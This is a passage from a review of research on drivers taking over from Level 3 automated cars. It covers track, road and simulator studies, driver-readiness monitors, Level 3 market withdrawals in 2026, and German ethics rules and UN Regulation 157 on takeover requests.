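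The assessors also took over 43 times without any request, often because the car was driving too slowly or had left a gap that invited others to cut in. The researchers caused some of these takeovers by letting large gaps develop. Between takeovers, the assessors kept checking the mirrors and neighbouring lanes, although the researchers had told them that the system was Level 3 and that they could look away. One briefly checked his phone, but this was an exception.

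Bazilinskyy and colleagues argue that the line between Levels 2 and 3 blurs if experts feel they have to watch the road in case of a takeover, because a Level 3 system is supposed to relieve them of that work. They propose requiring people to show that they can actively supervise automation before they get a licence to use a system that lets them look away.

The instructions weaken this conclusion. The researchers told the assessors that their primary task was to monitor the system, and asking people to describe what they notice encourages them to notice more. Assessors are unusually cautious by profession, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues accept that ordinary drivers may trust the system too much. The study shows that experts can treat Level 3 as Level 2, but not that most owners would. The assessors never had to drive, so the study also doesn't show how well they would have done it.

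### Rebuilding the scene after networked data disappear

A driver whose car loses its data link may face several of these problems at once. For example, a crash around the next bend becomes a hidden hazard if the car no longer receives the radio message warning of it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, drivers who took over for hidden hazards had about a second less to spare than for visible ones. If the car still has control and gives six seconds' notice, Vlakveld's results suggest that a driver who was playing a game will look at fewer than half of the places where danger could come from.

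The displays that help most may fail just when the driver has to take over. To mark a lane as free with a green carpet, the car must know what is approaching from behind in that lane. If it learns this from other cars' messages, it must remove the carpet when the messages stop. In Eriksson's scenario, the cars behind were closing at 40 km/h, or 11 metres a second. A carpet based on data five seconds old could mark a lane as free even though a car in it has since moved 55 metres closer. A car with its own rear-facing sensors could keep showing the carpet, provided they reach far enough back.

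Hopkins's reliability display would suit a link that deteriorates gradually. As a radio channel becomes crowded, the car can measure the growing delay and lower the bars, which would give the driver time to look up while the car still has good data. If the link were lost suddenly, the bars would drop from seven to two without giving the driver that time, and the display would be little more than an ordinary takeover request.

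The experiment in *Tunneled In* (2017) comes closer to a sudden loss. Its 30 drivers abruptly lost the automation 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a bend, and those busy with another task needed more time to make the transition. But the drivers could see the bend if they looked up, and they had lost automated steering rather than information about traffic they couldn't see.

None of these experiments gave drivers a picture of the traffic built from networked data and then took it away. Wang and colleagues left sudden system shutdowns out of their study. In a direct test, people would ride in a simulated platoon with such a picture. Researchers would cut the link while the car still kept its distance, then pause the simulation and ask where the surrounding vehicles were and what the car was still doing by itself. Drivers who remembered the old picture might do better than people who had been reading,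 or worse if they relied on it after it was out of date.

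## Takeovers on test tracks and public roads

On a test track, a driver who reacts too late hits a real object, though a soft one. Many of the track results come from Gothenburg, where researchers used a Volvo with a second steering wheel and set of pedals in the middle of the back seat. A second driver sat there and acted as the automation, a set-up known as a Wizard of Oz experiment. The person in the front seat felt real braking and judged real distances, which a simulator can only imitate.

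### Drivers who saw the object and still hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Seventy-six of them supervised what was in effect a Level 2 system, which followed another vehicle almost flawlessly for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed a garbage bag or an inflatable car. The system gave no warning and did not avoid the object. Twenty-one of the 76 (28 per cent) hit it while looking straight at it.

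These drivers appeared to be doing their job. The researchers had explained the system's limits and the driver's duty to supervise it, and used reminders that kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel.

In the Chalmers University of Technology thesis *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn (2022) went through the videos step by step. All but one of the drivers looked surprised when the object appeared. Those who crashed were generally later at every step after that, and some never put their hands on the wheel. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not make them steer sooner or prevent crashes. The inflatable car surprised drivers earlier than the bag did, but they did not steer any earlier.

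In interviews after the drive, those who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the object. Those who avoided the object had been unsure, or had expected the car to do nothing. Victor and colleagues therefore blame a mismatch between what drivers expected of the automation and what it could do. Ben made the same mistake in the earlier example, when he watched a stationary lorry and waited for his car to brake.

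The interviews are weak evidence by themselves, because drivers who have just hit an inflatable car have a motive to say they trusted the automation. The videos are stronger evidence because they rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that these drivers were looking elsewhere, but they can't show what the drivers were thinking. All 76 participants worked for Volvo Cars and may have trusted a Volvo more than other people would.

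The drivers in this experiment could see the object directly, with no relevant information hidden in radio data, but still did not act in time. This suggests that keeping a driver's eyes on the road is not enough to make him or her a good supervisor.

### What changes when the car asks

Pipkorn used the same swerving vehicle to test automation that let the driver look away and then issued a takeover request. The participants again drove for 30 minutes first. Some got the request 18 seconds before the car would reach the object, and others 9 seconds before. The vehicle ahead swerved about 3 seconds before the car would reach the object, so drivers had either 15 or 6 seconds to get ready before they could see the problem.

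Nobody hit the object, including a comparison group who had been driving with ACC. Drivers with the early request generally braked sooner, some of them before the object was visible. The ACC group reacted slightly sooner than the drivers with the late request.

People who were free to look away therefore did better than people who were supposed to be watching. Pipkorn thinks this is because the request made it clear who was responsible. To take over, drivers had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds, and after that they could hardly think the car was still driving. This is plausible, but the drivers in the two experiments also had different instructions and a different kind of automation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the request.

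In another track experiment, 17 drivers steered through simulated roadworks three times, once after driving manually and twice after playing a game while the car drove itself. The request to take over came five or six seconds before the vehicle ahead moved aside and revealed the cones. All the drivers got through without hitting a cone, and drove about as well as they had after driving manually. They had met the roadworks before, which made the task easier. The length of the automated stretch made little difference, although *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) claims this only for stretches of less than 15 minutes.

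#### A head start that simulator drivers did not get

These results look much better than those from simulators, and Pipkorn argues that timing explains part of the gap. In Gold's simulator experiment, the takeover request came just as the crash ahead became visible. The manual drivers already had their hands on the wheel, while those in automated cars still had to look up and move into position.

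Suppose that a driver needs 2 seconds to get into position and 1 second to decide to brake. If the takeover request comes as the obstacle appears, a driver who was reading on a tablet brakes after 3 seconds and a manual driver after 1, even if automation has not impaired the reader's judgement. Pipkorn attributes this delay to "preparation-action time". A researcher who ignores it may mistake the time spent putting down the tablet for a loss of situation awareness. If the request comes 6 seconds before the obstacle, the reader is already in position when it appears, and both drivers brake 1 second later.

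However, the car in the track experiments could give that head start only because the experimenters knew where the object was. A real car following another vehicle may not detect an object until that vehicle swerves, which is also when the driver sees it, so Gold's timing is more realistic for this situation.

The track results therefore apply mainly to cars that get an earlier warning from a map or by radio.

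### Where drivers look after a request on a public road

*Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022) reports a study in which 30 Volvo employees drove on public roads around Gothenburg with speed limits of 70 and 80 km/h. The car again had a human driver in the back seat. Participants could see this person's head and shoulders, and the researchers told them that the person was supervising the automation for safety. Each participant had four stretches of automated driving of four to six minutes each, and could use a phone or read.

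The researchers describe the system as roughly Level 4 because it was fully responsible for driving while it was on. But it still issued takeover requests, and drivers were expected to respond, so their task was much like that at Level 3. None of the requests occurred in an emergency. Cameras recorded where participants looked, both in the automated car and when they drove the same roads themselves.

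| | Automated driving | Manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of time looking at the road ahead | 41% | 75% |
| Looks away that lasted 2 seconds or less | 62% | 98% |
| Longest look away | about 5 minutes | 3.6 seconds |

These drivers behaved more like the intended users of a Level 3 car than the Dutch driving assessors did, who kept checking the traffic between takeovers.

When the takeover request sounded, 37 per cent of drivers were looking at the road. One second later, only 8 per cent were. The request had drawn their eyes to the instrument cluster, which displayed the message "Autopilot ending" and a red bar that shrank over six seconds. After three-quarters of the requests, drivers looked at the cluster at least twice. They took about 15 seconds to return to their normal pattern of watching the road, in which time a car at 80 km/h covers 333 metres.

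Pipkorn's thesis also describes the drivers' movements. All the drivers switched the automation off within ten seconds, but in 5 per cent of cases they did so without first looking at the road. A test that measured only takeover time would have counted these cases as successes. Drivers who were looking at something like a phone when the request came reached every step of the takeover later than those who were looking ahead.

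Drivers watched the road about as much after the fourth takeover request as after the first, though four requests in an hour may be too few to change their habits.

This display may be partly at fault, because it put both the message and the countdown below the driver's view of the road. Pipkorn and colleagues accept that other designs could produce different results. A design that drew attention to the windscreen might avoid the drop to 8 per cent, but a driver absorbed in a phone would still have to find out what was happening outside. Pipkorn also suggests that the car could keep the automation on until the driver has looked ahead. That would prevent the 5 per cent of takeovers made without looking, but only if the car can keep driving safely until then.

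### When Level 2 drivers step in themselves

Drivers initiate most takeovers on public roads today. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 people driving 99 models of car with Level 2 systems. About two-thirds of the recordings came from cars using the manufacturer's system, and the rest came from cars running openpilot, software that owners can add to a car. Each recording runs from ten seconds before the system switched off to ten seconds after.

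About 60 per cent of the takeovers were for a turn, a lane change, or a stop at a traffic light or sign. Wang and Zhou excluded these and some unclear cases, and studied 6,206 in which the car continued in its lane. In 65.6 per cent of the cases where these drivers braked or steered, they started before the system switched off. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds. Because pressing the brake commonly switches the system off, this figure mostly reflects how quickly the car responds to the pedal, not the driver's reaction time.

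#### A takeover that is still getting worse

Wang and Zhou then measured time-to-collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was closing on a vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time-to-collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had been at any point in the previous five. Where the driver braked, the average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

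This sounds like evidence that drivers took over badly, but a simple case shows why it need not be. If a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s, its time-to-collision is 3 seconds. The driver brakes so that the closing speed falls by 2 m/s every second. The cars come no nearer than 5 metres, so the braking is enough. But at first the gap shrinks faster, in proportion, than the closing speed does, and the time-to-collision drops to about 2.2 seconds before it recovers. The general condition is that time-to-collision rises only when

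*b* > *c*² / *s*

where *b* is the rate at which the closing speed falls, *c* is the closing speed and *s* is the gap. Here that is 3.3 m/s², twice what the driver needs to avoid a collision.

The result shows that measurement should continue after the moment of handover. The typical closing conflict took about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter lasted more than five seconds. "Resolved" here means only that the car had stopped closing the gap or that time-to-collision had returned to its earlier level.

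In a review of 749 of the more dangerous takeovers, the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle in its path in 43 per cent of cases. In about 30 per cent of those rapid approaches, the vehicle visible in the video was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared there late, or did not match the data. Some of these may have been silent failures, but the recordings can't be used to tell whether the car's controller missed the vehicle or only the logging system did.

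#### What the clips leave out

A driver who failed to take over before a crash would not appear in an ordinary takeover clip, so researchers can't use the collection to measure how often drivers miss a hazard. The collection has no video of the driver's face and does not always show whether the driver or the car ended the automated driving. It is also impossible to know what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened.

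In interviews reported in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Tesla users describe taking over because of parked cars, debris, trains and pedestrians. One user had not seen an object in the road until a passenger pointed it out. The user said, "I would have hit that if I didn't take over." In a recording of the car's movements, this would look like a successful intervention by an attentive driver.

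These takeovers provide little evidence of how a Level 3 driver would respond to a takeover request, because a driver who decides to step in has normally already seen the hazard.

### Where the road agrees with the simulator

A simulator can usually show which of two conditions is worse, but it is less reliable for measuring how much worse. Pipkorn draws this conclusion from earlier comparisons between simulators and real cars, and the takeover evidence broadly fits it. In both settings, drivers respond more slowly when looking at a phone, brake earlier when the request comes earlier, and take a while to return to normal after taking control.

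The numbers from simulators and test tracks match less well. In simulators, drivers first looked at the road within about 2 seconds of a request on average, compared with about 3 seconds on a test track. Drivers in simulators also braked or swerved much harder after automated driving than after manual driving, but the difference was small in Pipkorn's track experiments. The simulator's artificial forces and the head start may each explain some of this. To separate the two, researchers would have to run the same event, with the same timing, in both settings.

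Some apparent conflicts between studies disappear when the drivers' tasks are taken into account. Merat's simulator drivers were looking at the road about 70 per cent of the time five seconds after a scheduled request. In Gothenburg, the median over the first six seconds was 34 per cent. Merat's drivers had to look at the road while the automation was on, whereas the Gothenburg drivers could do as they liked until a countdown appeared below the windscreen. The difference may have more to do with the instructions and the display than with being on a real road.

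The two studies also give different recovery times, 35 to 40 seconds in the simulator and 15 seconds on the road. Merat measured how long steering took to become steady, while Pipkorn and colleagues measured how long drivers took to watch the road normally. Both figures could be right, because a driver can look in the right direction while still steering unevenly.

Researchers can't ethically create an emergency in live traffic as they can in a simulator, so the on-road takeover requests were harmless. These studies also shared a weakness of simulator research, because the participants had practised and knew that requests might come.

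### What a crash can and cannot prove

In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*, the backup driver had been watching television on her phone. In March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 crashed in China shortly after its driver took over from the assistance system.

Neither the Uber case nor the Xiaomi case was a Level 3 takeover. Uber's backup driver was there to watch the road, and the Xiaomi driver was using a Level 2 system, which requires the same. The Uber case proves that a person whose only duty is to supervise can stop doing it, with fatal results. It doesn't establish how often this happens, because nobody investigates the trips on which a distracted supervisor avoids a crash. To determine whether an attentive driver would have saved the pedestrian, an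 investigator has to work out when she became visible and how long a person would have needed to brake.

The Xiaomi case raises a different problem, because a driver can be in control at the moment of impact without having had a fair chance to avoid it. In an invented example, a driver takes over at 100 km/h, 2 seconds (56 metres) from a barrier. If he brakes at 8 m/s² at once, he stops about 7 metres short. If he needs half a second to reach the pedal, he hits the barrier at about 37 km/h. The record would show a human driving in both cases, and in the second it would be easy to conclude that he had caused the crash.

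An investigator therefore needs to know when the hazard became detectable, when the car gave a warning, and when the driver looked up and braked. Timing also matters for crash statistics. If officials counted only crashes in which the automation was still on at impact, they would miss those in which the driver took over too late to avoid the collision. Wang and Zhou's results suggest that it would be risky to leave these crashes out, since conflicts often keep getting worse just after the system switches off.

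### Level 3 cars at the end of 2026

Customers' own Level 3 cars would provide the most direct evidence, but there have been few, and their automated driving has worked only under narrow conditions. Mercedes-Benz later raised Drive Pilot's limit in Germany from 60 to 95 km/h. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that in the United States the system worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). Customers had to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which went on sale in Germany in 2024, was limited to 60 km/h.

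Mercedes left its Level 3 system out of the facelifted S-Class and EQS of 2026, and BMW dropped its own from the facelifted 7 Series that year. According to TechRider's *De ce renunță BMW și Mercedes la Nivelul 3 de conducere autonomă*, BMW's Level 3 option had cost 6,000 euros. Its Level 2 replacement costs 1,450 euros and allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h, as long as the driver keeps watching the road.

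Reports differ on whether Mercedes has given up on Level 3. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that the company plans to skip it and move to Level 4, which its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, doesn't expect in a production Mercedes until after 2030. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that Mercedes is still working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h but has given no date. The second account is more specific and cites a June statement by the company's head of driver assistance that Mercedes was not abandoning Level 3.

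#### Commercial reasons and safety reasons

The companies gave mainly commercial reasons. Mercedes cited weak demand and high production costs. It had also ended its contract with Luminar, which supplied the system's lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). A BMW spokesman quoted in HDmotori's *Passo indietro Mercedes e BMW sulla guida autonoma* blamed the costs of the system, of validating it and of keeping up with regulation. S&P Global added in an April 2026 analysis that the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is driving, whereas the driver remains responsible at Level 2. Stellantis shelved its own Level 3 programme in 2025, also citing cost and limited interest.

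None of these statements includes a claim that drivers were taking over badly. FleetPoint's trade article *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* does discuss the handover, citing unnamed experts on how hard it is for a car to keep driving safely while it waits for a person to take over. That is a reasonable engineering concern, but it is poor evidence of why BMW or Mercedes paused Level 3.

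Still, cost and safety are hard to separate completely. A company that accepts liability has to pay for enough testing to be confident in its car, and the low speed limits that made these systems unattractive also made safe driving easier. Level 3 would probably be cheaper to sell if takeovers were simple and reliable. The withdrawals are therefore weak evidence that the handover problem is expensive, but they are not evidence that it caused crashes.

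#### Who is still pursuing Level 3

Not all other manufacturers have followed BMW and Mercedes. Honda was the first to sell a Level 3 car, in Japan in 2021, and Hua and colleagues list Honda and General Motors among the companies with further Level 3 plans. According to S&P Global, Ford and General Motors are extending hands-free Level 2 systems to more models. It expects advanced Level 2 to grow much faster than Level 3 up to 2030.

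Hua and colleagues report that nine brands, including BYD, GAC, BMW and Mercedes-Benz, had announced licences to test Level 3 cars on public roads in China. A test licence does not allow a company to sell the cars to the public.

#### The record so far

Hua and colleagues found no crash involving a Mercedes or BMW Level 3 system in the reports published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration up to 13 June 2025. This means almost nothing for BMW, which sold its system only in Germany. For Mercedes, the finding covers only driving in two states, in slow traffic and good weather.

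A crash-free record is hard to interpret without knowing the distance driven. If a fleet has covered a million kilometres at Level 3 without a crash, its true rate could still be as high as three crashes per million kilometres. At that rate, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of covering the distance without a crash. For a fleet that has covered only 100,000 kilometres without a crash, the same reasoning rules out only rates above 30 per million kilometres.

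Crash reports also leave out drivers who responded late to a takeover request, looked only at the dashboard, or let the car stop in its lane while other traffic went around it. Hua and colleagues write that little is known about how safe Level 3 systems are in everyday use. To find out, researchers would need manufacturers' records of how many requests their cars issued, how many of those requests drivers missed, and what happened in the seconds after each takeover.

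## Measuring whether a driver is ready

A Level 3 car needs to estimate whether the driver is ready to take over while the driver is still reading or watching a film. Records of past takeovers are not enough for this, because they identify failures only after they happen. Driver monitoring systems try to make the estimate using sensors in the cabin.

### What a car can observe and what it has to infer

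A camera facing the driver can track the direction of the head and eyes and how far the eyelids have closed. Other cameras can show the driver's posture and whether the hands are on the wheel or holding a phone. A smartwatch can measure heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when stress makes a person sweat. The car's software can also report what is playing on its screen.

The car has to infer from these signals whether the driver could take over safely in the current situation, which depends on the road and the warning time as well as on the driver.

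Checking that somebody is awake in the driver's seat is much easier than checking that they are ready to drive. European rules already require new cars to warn drowsy or distracted drivers, as Rezaei and Azarmi note in *Driver-Net* (2025). But a driver who is awake may be absorbed in an email, and even watching the road is not enough. Some drivers in the Gothenburg track experiments saw the object and still hit it, and a monitor that checked only for an awake person in the seat would have passed them all.

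Rezaei and Azarmi tried to estimate readiness itself from three-camera video of 30 drivers in the University of Leeds driving simulator. Their software matched the readiness labels 69 per cent of the time using hand position alone and 71 per cent using posture alone. Head direction alone gave 43 per cent, less than the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss. Combining all three gave 87 per cent, and adding information from the full video raised this to 95.8 per cent.

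Two experts watched the recordings and labeled whether the driver was ready. The software was therefore trained to match the judgments of observers, who can't see when a driver facing the road is thinking about something else. It was not trained on how takeovers turned out.

The researchers' counts imply that about 90 per cent of the test videos were labelled "not ready", so a program that always gave that answer would have scored about 90 per cent, compared with the software's 95.8 per cent. In a second test, which rotated through all the videos, always answering "not ready" would have scored only 60 per cent, and the software reached 95.4 per cent. That result is more convincing, but Rezaei and Azarmi do not report testing the software on drivers who were absent from its training videos.

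### How DeepTake predicts a takeover

In *DeepTake*, Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues (2021) trained a system on what drivers did after a takeover request. Twenty people aged 18 to 30 used a simple driving simulator with a 30-inch monitor. While the car drove itself, they talked, used their phones, read or did arithmetic. Each person faced 45 events in about an hour: 18 hazards with a takeover request, 9 hazards without one and 18 false alarms. The analysis included 17 of the 20 people because the others had missing data.

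DeepTake used 21 measurements from the ten seconds before each takeover request. They covered eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance, the driver's current activity, the car's speed and position, and questionnaire answers about stress and workload. One was the distance to the hazard, which a real car can measure only if it has detected the hazard.

The researchers fed the measurements into neural networks, programs that adjust their internal settings until their outputs match labelled examples. Separate networks predicted intention (whether the driver would respond), takeover time and takeover quality. The researchers compared the networks with six other machine-learning methods.

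| Prediction | How the researchers labelled each event | DeepTake's accuracy | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Did the driver press the takeover buttons before reaching the incident? | 96% | 92% |
| Time | Under 2.6 s, 2.6 to 6.1 s, or over 6.1 s | 93% | 73% |
| Quality | Did the car move sideways by about one lane, too far, or too little? | 83% | 82% |

The quality label suits a driver who has to swerve around an obstacle. A driver who braked safely to a stop behind it would have been labelled low quality because they stayed in the lane. The time label puts drivers who need 7 and 12 seconds in the same class, although a designer choosing a time budget most needs to tell them apart. When the researchers used five classes of takeover time, accuracy fell to 77 per cent, and those two drivers would still have shared the slowest class, which began at 6.1 seconds.

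Pakdamanian and colleagues randomly assigned 70 per cent of the data to training the networks, 15 per cent to deciding when to stop training and 15 per cent to the final test. A random split can put the same person's takeovers in both the training and the test data, so a network may do well by learning that person's habits. The researchers also ran a cross-validation, in which they repeatedly trained on most of the data and tested on the rest, and say they kept each driver's data in one group. The paper does not make clear which procedure produced the headline figures.

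The data set also covers only 17 young adults. Its roughly 2 million observations come from just 765 events, with 2,560 readings each. Sun and colleagues warn that trained models of this kind may be brittle when a driver responds unusually or the hazard is new.

### The same driver in different scenes

*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence that a monitor also needs information about the road. In the study, 38 drivers each took over six times in a simulator. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped, or a crashed or stopped vehicle blocking the left lane. Before each takeover, the drivers had no other task, held a conversation, or did a memory task in which they compared each item they heard with the one two places earlier.

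A wristband measured heart rate and skin conductance. A forehead sensor used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen at the front of the brain, which usually rises with mental effort. The drivers also rated their workload after each takeover.

With no extra task, drivers took about 15.1 seconds from their first input to deal with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds to deal with the crash. They braked harder for the pedestrian, averaging 3.3 m/s² compared with 2.1 for the crash. The conversation and the memory task changed the time for the pedestrian by less than half a second. Azimi and colleagues think drivers took longer with the pedestrian because they had to keep working out what he or she would do next.

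The body signals did not follow this pattern. Neither skin conductance nor heart-rate variability differed significantly between the two hazards. Drivers had about two skin responses during the memory task, compared with about five when they had no task, even though the memory task should have raised arousal. They also rated the memory task as less demanding than having no task.

Azimi and colleagues suggest that watching automation and waiting for trouble is itself demanding, or that drivers neglected the memory task to watch the road. Part of the drop may have occurred because the periods with a task were shorter, since the number of skin responses per minute did not differ significantly.

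A monitor that watches only the driver could therefore give the same reading before both hazards, even though one takes 6.5 seconds longer to deal with. To make a prediction, the car has to combine the reading with information about the scene. Azimi and colleagues propose that the car identify the type of hazard and warn earlier about pedestrians. It may not have time to do that in a sudden takeover, but it has data on its speed, the type of road and the gap ahead well in advance.

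The experiment does not show that a monitor can ignore what the driver is doing. Both tasks left the driver's eyes free for the road, unlike using a phone. Timing also started at the driver's first input, so the durations leave out any delay in looking up or reaching for the wheel. The pedestrian event always came before the crash event, so practice may explain some of the difference between them. Finally, the analysis compared average results across conditions. It did not test whether a driver's signals predicted that same driver's takeover, which a monitor would have to predict.

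### Predictions for drivers the system has never met

A readiness monitor in a production car has to work for drivers who were not in its training data. *VISTA-DZ* (2026) reports a test on new drivers for a different task, predicting what drivers do when a traffic light turns yellow as they approach. The researchers trained their system on 19 simulator drivers, tested it on a twentieth, and repeated this until every driver had been the test case. It was right 90 per cent of the time on average, but only 66 per cent for one driver. A system trained on all 20 and tested on six people on real roads was right 85 per cent of the time. A readiness monitor with a similar average could still misjudge an unusual driver, the kind it is most important to catch.

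In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to predict takeovers in everyday driving. They used recordings from 150 people with Level 2 systems and kept the recordings from 20 of them for the final test. A model had to use five seconds of data, which could include video of the road and the cabin, to predict whether the driver would take over within the next three seconds.

With pedal and steering signals, the best model detected 28 per cent of takeovers at one false alarm per hour. Without those signals, and using only data from at least one second before the driver began to act, the models detected no more than 2 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. Most of their apparent ability to predict takeovers had come from detecting ones that were already under way.

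These drivers nearly always chose to take over themselves, and predicting that choice is a different problem from judging whether they could respond to a request. But a readiness system could likewise seem to predict better than it does if its test data included the driver's first movements after the request. DeepTake avoided this by using only earlier data. Wang and colleagues expect better gaze or body measurements to help with predicting in advance. Azimi's results give reason to doubt that body signals alone would be enough.

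### What a monitor's errors cost

In a hypothetical example, 5 per cent of drivers are unready at a given moment, and a monitor detects 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the ready drivers. Among 1,000 drivers, it would detect 45 of the 50 who are unready and wrongly flag 95 of the 950 who are ready. About two-thirds of its 140 alarms would therefore be false, and it would miss 5 unready drivers, or 0.5 per cent of all drivers.

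This monitor classifies 900 of the 1,000 drivers correctly. One that never raised an alarm would classify 950 correctly, but it would be useless because it would miss all 50 drivers who aren't ready. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to compare monitors when most drivers are ready.

A designer can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the monitor raises an alarm, but the monitor will then miss more unready drivers. The second column below assumes a setting that detects 70 per cent of unready drivers and flags 2 per cent of ready drivers.

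| Per 1,000 drivers | Sensitive setting | Less sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Unready drivers caught | 45 | 35 |
| Unready drivers missed | 5 | 15 |
| Ready drivers flagged | 95 | 19 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 68% | 35% |

When the monitor misses an unready driver, the car continues at full speed even though the driver can't take over. Nobody discovers the error unless the car issues a takeover request. False alarms usually do less harm but happen far more often. Pakdamanian and colleagues note that frequent alarms can startle drivers and raise their stress, and drivers may also learn to ignore them. If the car responds to an alarm by stopping in its lane, a false alarm leaves a stationary vehicle on the motorway.

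The 10 per cent error rate also applies to a single check. If the car checked once a minute and the errors were independent, a ready driver would get six false alarms an hour. A real monitor's errors would probably cluster, for instance when a driver's sunglasses hide their eyes.

Both kinds of error are more likely in a platoon than in a single car. In an eight-car platoon with seven followers, the chance that at least one follower is unready is about 30 per cent, assuming the drivers are independent. With the sensitive monitor, the chance that at least one is unready and missed is about 3 per cent. But a single check would flag at least one follower in about 65 per cent of such platoons. If the platoon opened its gaps at every alarm, it would seldom travel close together for long.

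### Whether detecting an unready driver helps

Detecting that a driver is asleep is more useful before the car needs to hand over control, while it can still change how much it will need from the driver. If the car detects this only at the handover, its request will fail because the driver is still asleep.

The mildest response is to ask the driver to pay more attention, since a false alarm then only interrupts them. Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, in *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance from the University of York, propose doing this when the predicted takeover time is longer than the warning the car can give, or when the predicted takeover quality is too low.

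The car can also slow down. Suppose its sensors detect a stationary obstacle 200 metres ahead, and an absorbed driver needs 9 seconds to take over and avoid it. At 100 km/h, the car reaches the obstacle in 7.2 seconds. At 80 km/h, it takes 9 seconds, so the driver has just enough time. For a planned exit, the car can keep its speed and send the request earlier.

If the driver is asleep or ill, the car has to stop relying on them to take over. Rezaei and Azarmi expect it to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. If it does this while everything still works, it may be able to reach a lay-by instead of stopping in its lane.

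Azimi and colleagues suggest keeping drivers ready by giving them a light, structured task instead of leaving them to watch with nothing else to do. Their experiment supports this only weakly, since the tasks did not clearly improve takeovers.

These responses answer the objection only to the extent that the car can manage without the driver. If a driver falls asleep in a tunnel with no hard shoulder and the radar fails a moment later, a Level 3 car may have no driver able to take over and nowhere safe to stop. A monitor could reduce that risk by ending automated driving before the tunnel if the driver seemed drowsy. It could also keep a car out of a platoon, or make it follow at a longer gap, until its driver was ready. But even with a perfect monitor, the driver would not be a usable fallback at a gap of 5 metres.

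## What ethics bodies and regulators require of the driver and the car

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed 14 people to write ethical guidelines for automated and connected driving. They included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop, the president of the motoring club ADAC, and senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules in June 2017, and three of them deal with takeovers:

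- Rule 16: It must be clear at all times whether the person or the car is responsible for control, and the car should keep a record of this.
- Rule 17: Designers must make an abrupt emergency handover to the driver almost unnecessary. To avoid overloading people, systems should adapt to the way people communicate instead of expecting people to adapt.
- Rule 19: In an emergency, the car must reach a "safe condition" without human help.

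The Commission explains that Level 3 would not benefit drivers if the car could hand over abruptly, presumably because they could never turn to anything else. It asks for an "appropriate transitional period" and wants the car to keep control in an emergency that leaves no time to hand over. The German federal government's action plan repeats the demand for adequate handover time (Bundesregierung, 2017), but neither it nor the Commission says how many seconds that would be. An expert quoted in the Science Media Center's *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor* commented that other groups had already set out many of the rules as rather abstract goals, and that much work remained to reach them.

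Rule 19 is hard to reconcile with Level 3, because a car that could always reach a safe condition by itself would be Level 4 under SAE's definitions. The Commission did concentrate on Levels 4 and 5.

In rule 6, the Commission also warns against "degrading the subject to a mere network element". The rule is about laws or circumstances that would force people to use fully automated transport, and the Commission was defending the freedom to drive oneself. The phrase could also describe a driver in a platoon, who has no say while the network works and gets the controls when it fails, but the Commission did not apply it to fallback drivers.

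Its most relevant suggestion for networked traffic is that makers consider whether a car could keep its driver safe without an external connection. It also proposes checking the on-board systems, the connection to the maker's servers and the latest critical updates. If any of these checks fails, the car should indicate that the automated function is unavailable. This could stop someone from starting an automated trip without a connection, but it does not cover what a car should do if it loses the connection at 100 km/h.

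### From takeover request to standstill under UN rules

The Commission's rules have no legal force, but *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is legally binding in countries that apply it. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties. The version of the regulation that took effect in January 2023 covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h. These systems may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

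The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. The car must issue one in several situations:

- Before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds.
- For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling off a lorry, it must ask as soon as it detects the event.
- If a failure prevents the system from meeting the regulation's requirements, it must ask as soon as it detects the failure.
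- It must ask if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second, unbuckles the seat belt or no longer seems available.

What follows is a fixed sequence:

| Time after the request | What the car does if the driver does not respond |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, turns off films and other entertainment on its screens, and keeps driving |
| By 4 s | Makes the warning stronger and adds a vibration or other physical signal |
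| 10 s or later | Starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, with hazard lights on and braking that should normally not exceed 4 m/s² |
| At standstill | Switches the automation off and leaves the hazard lights on |

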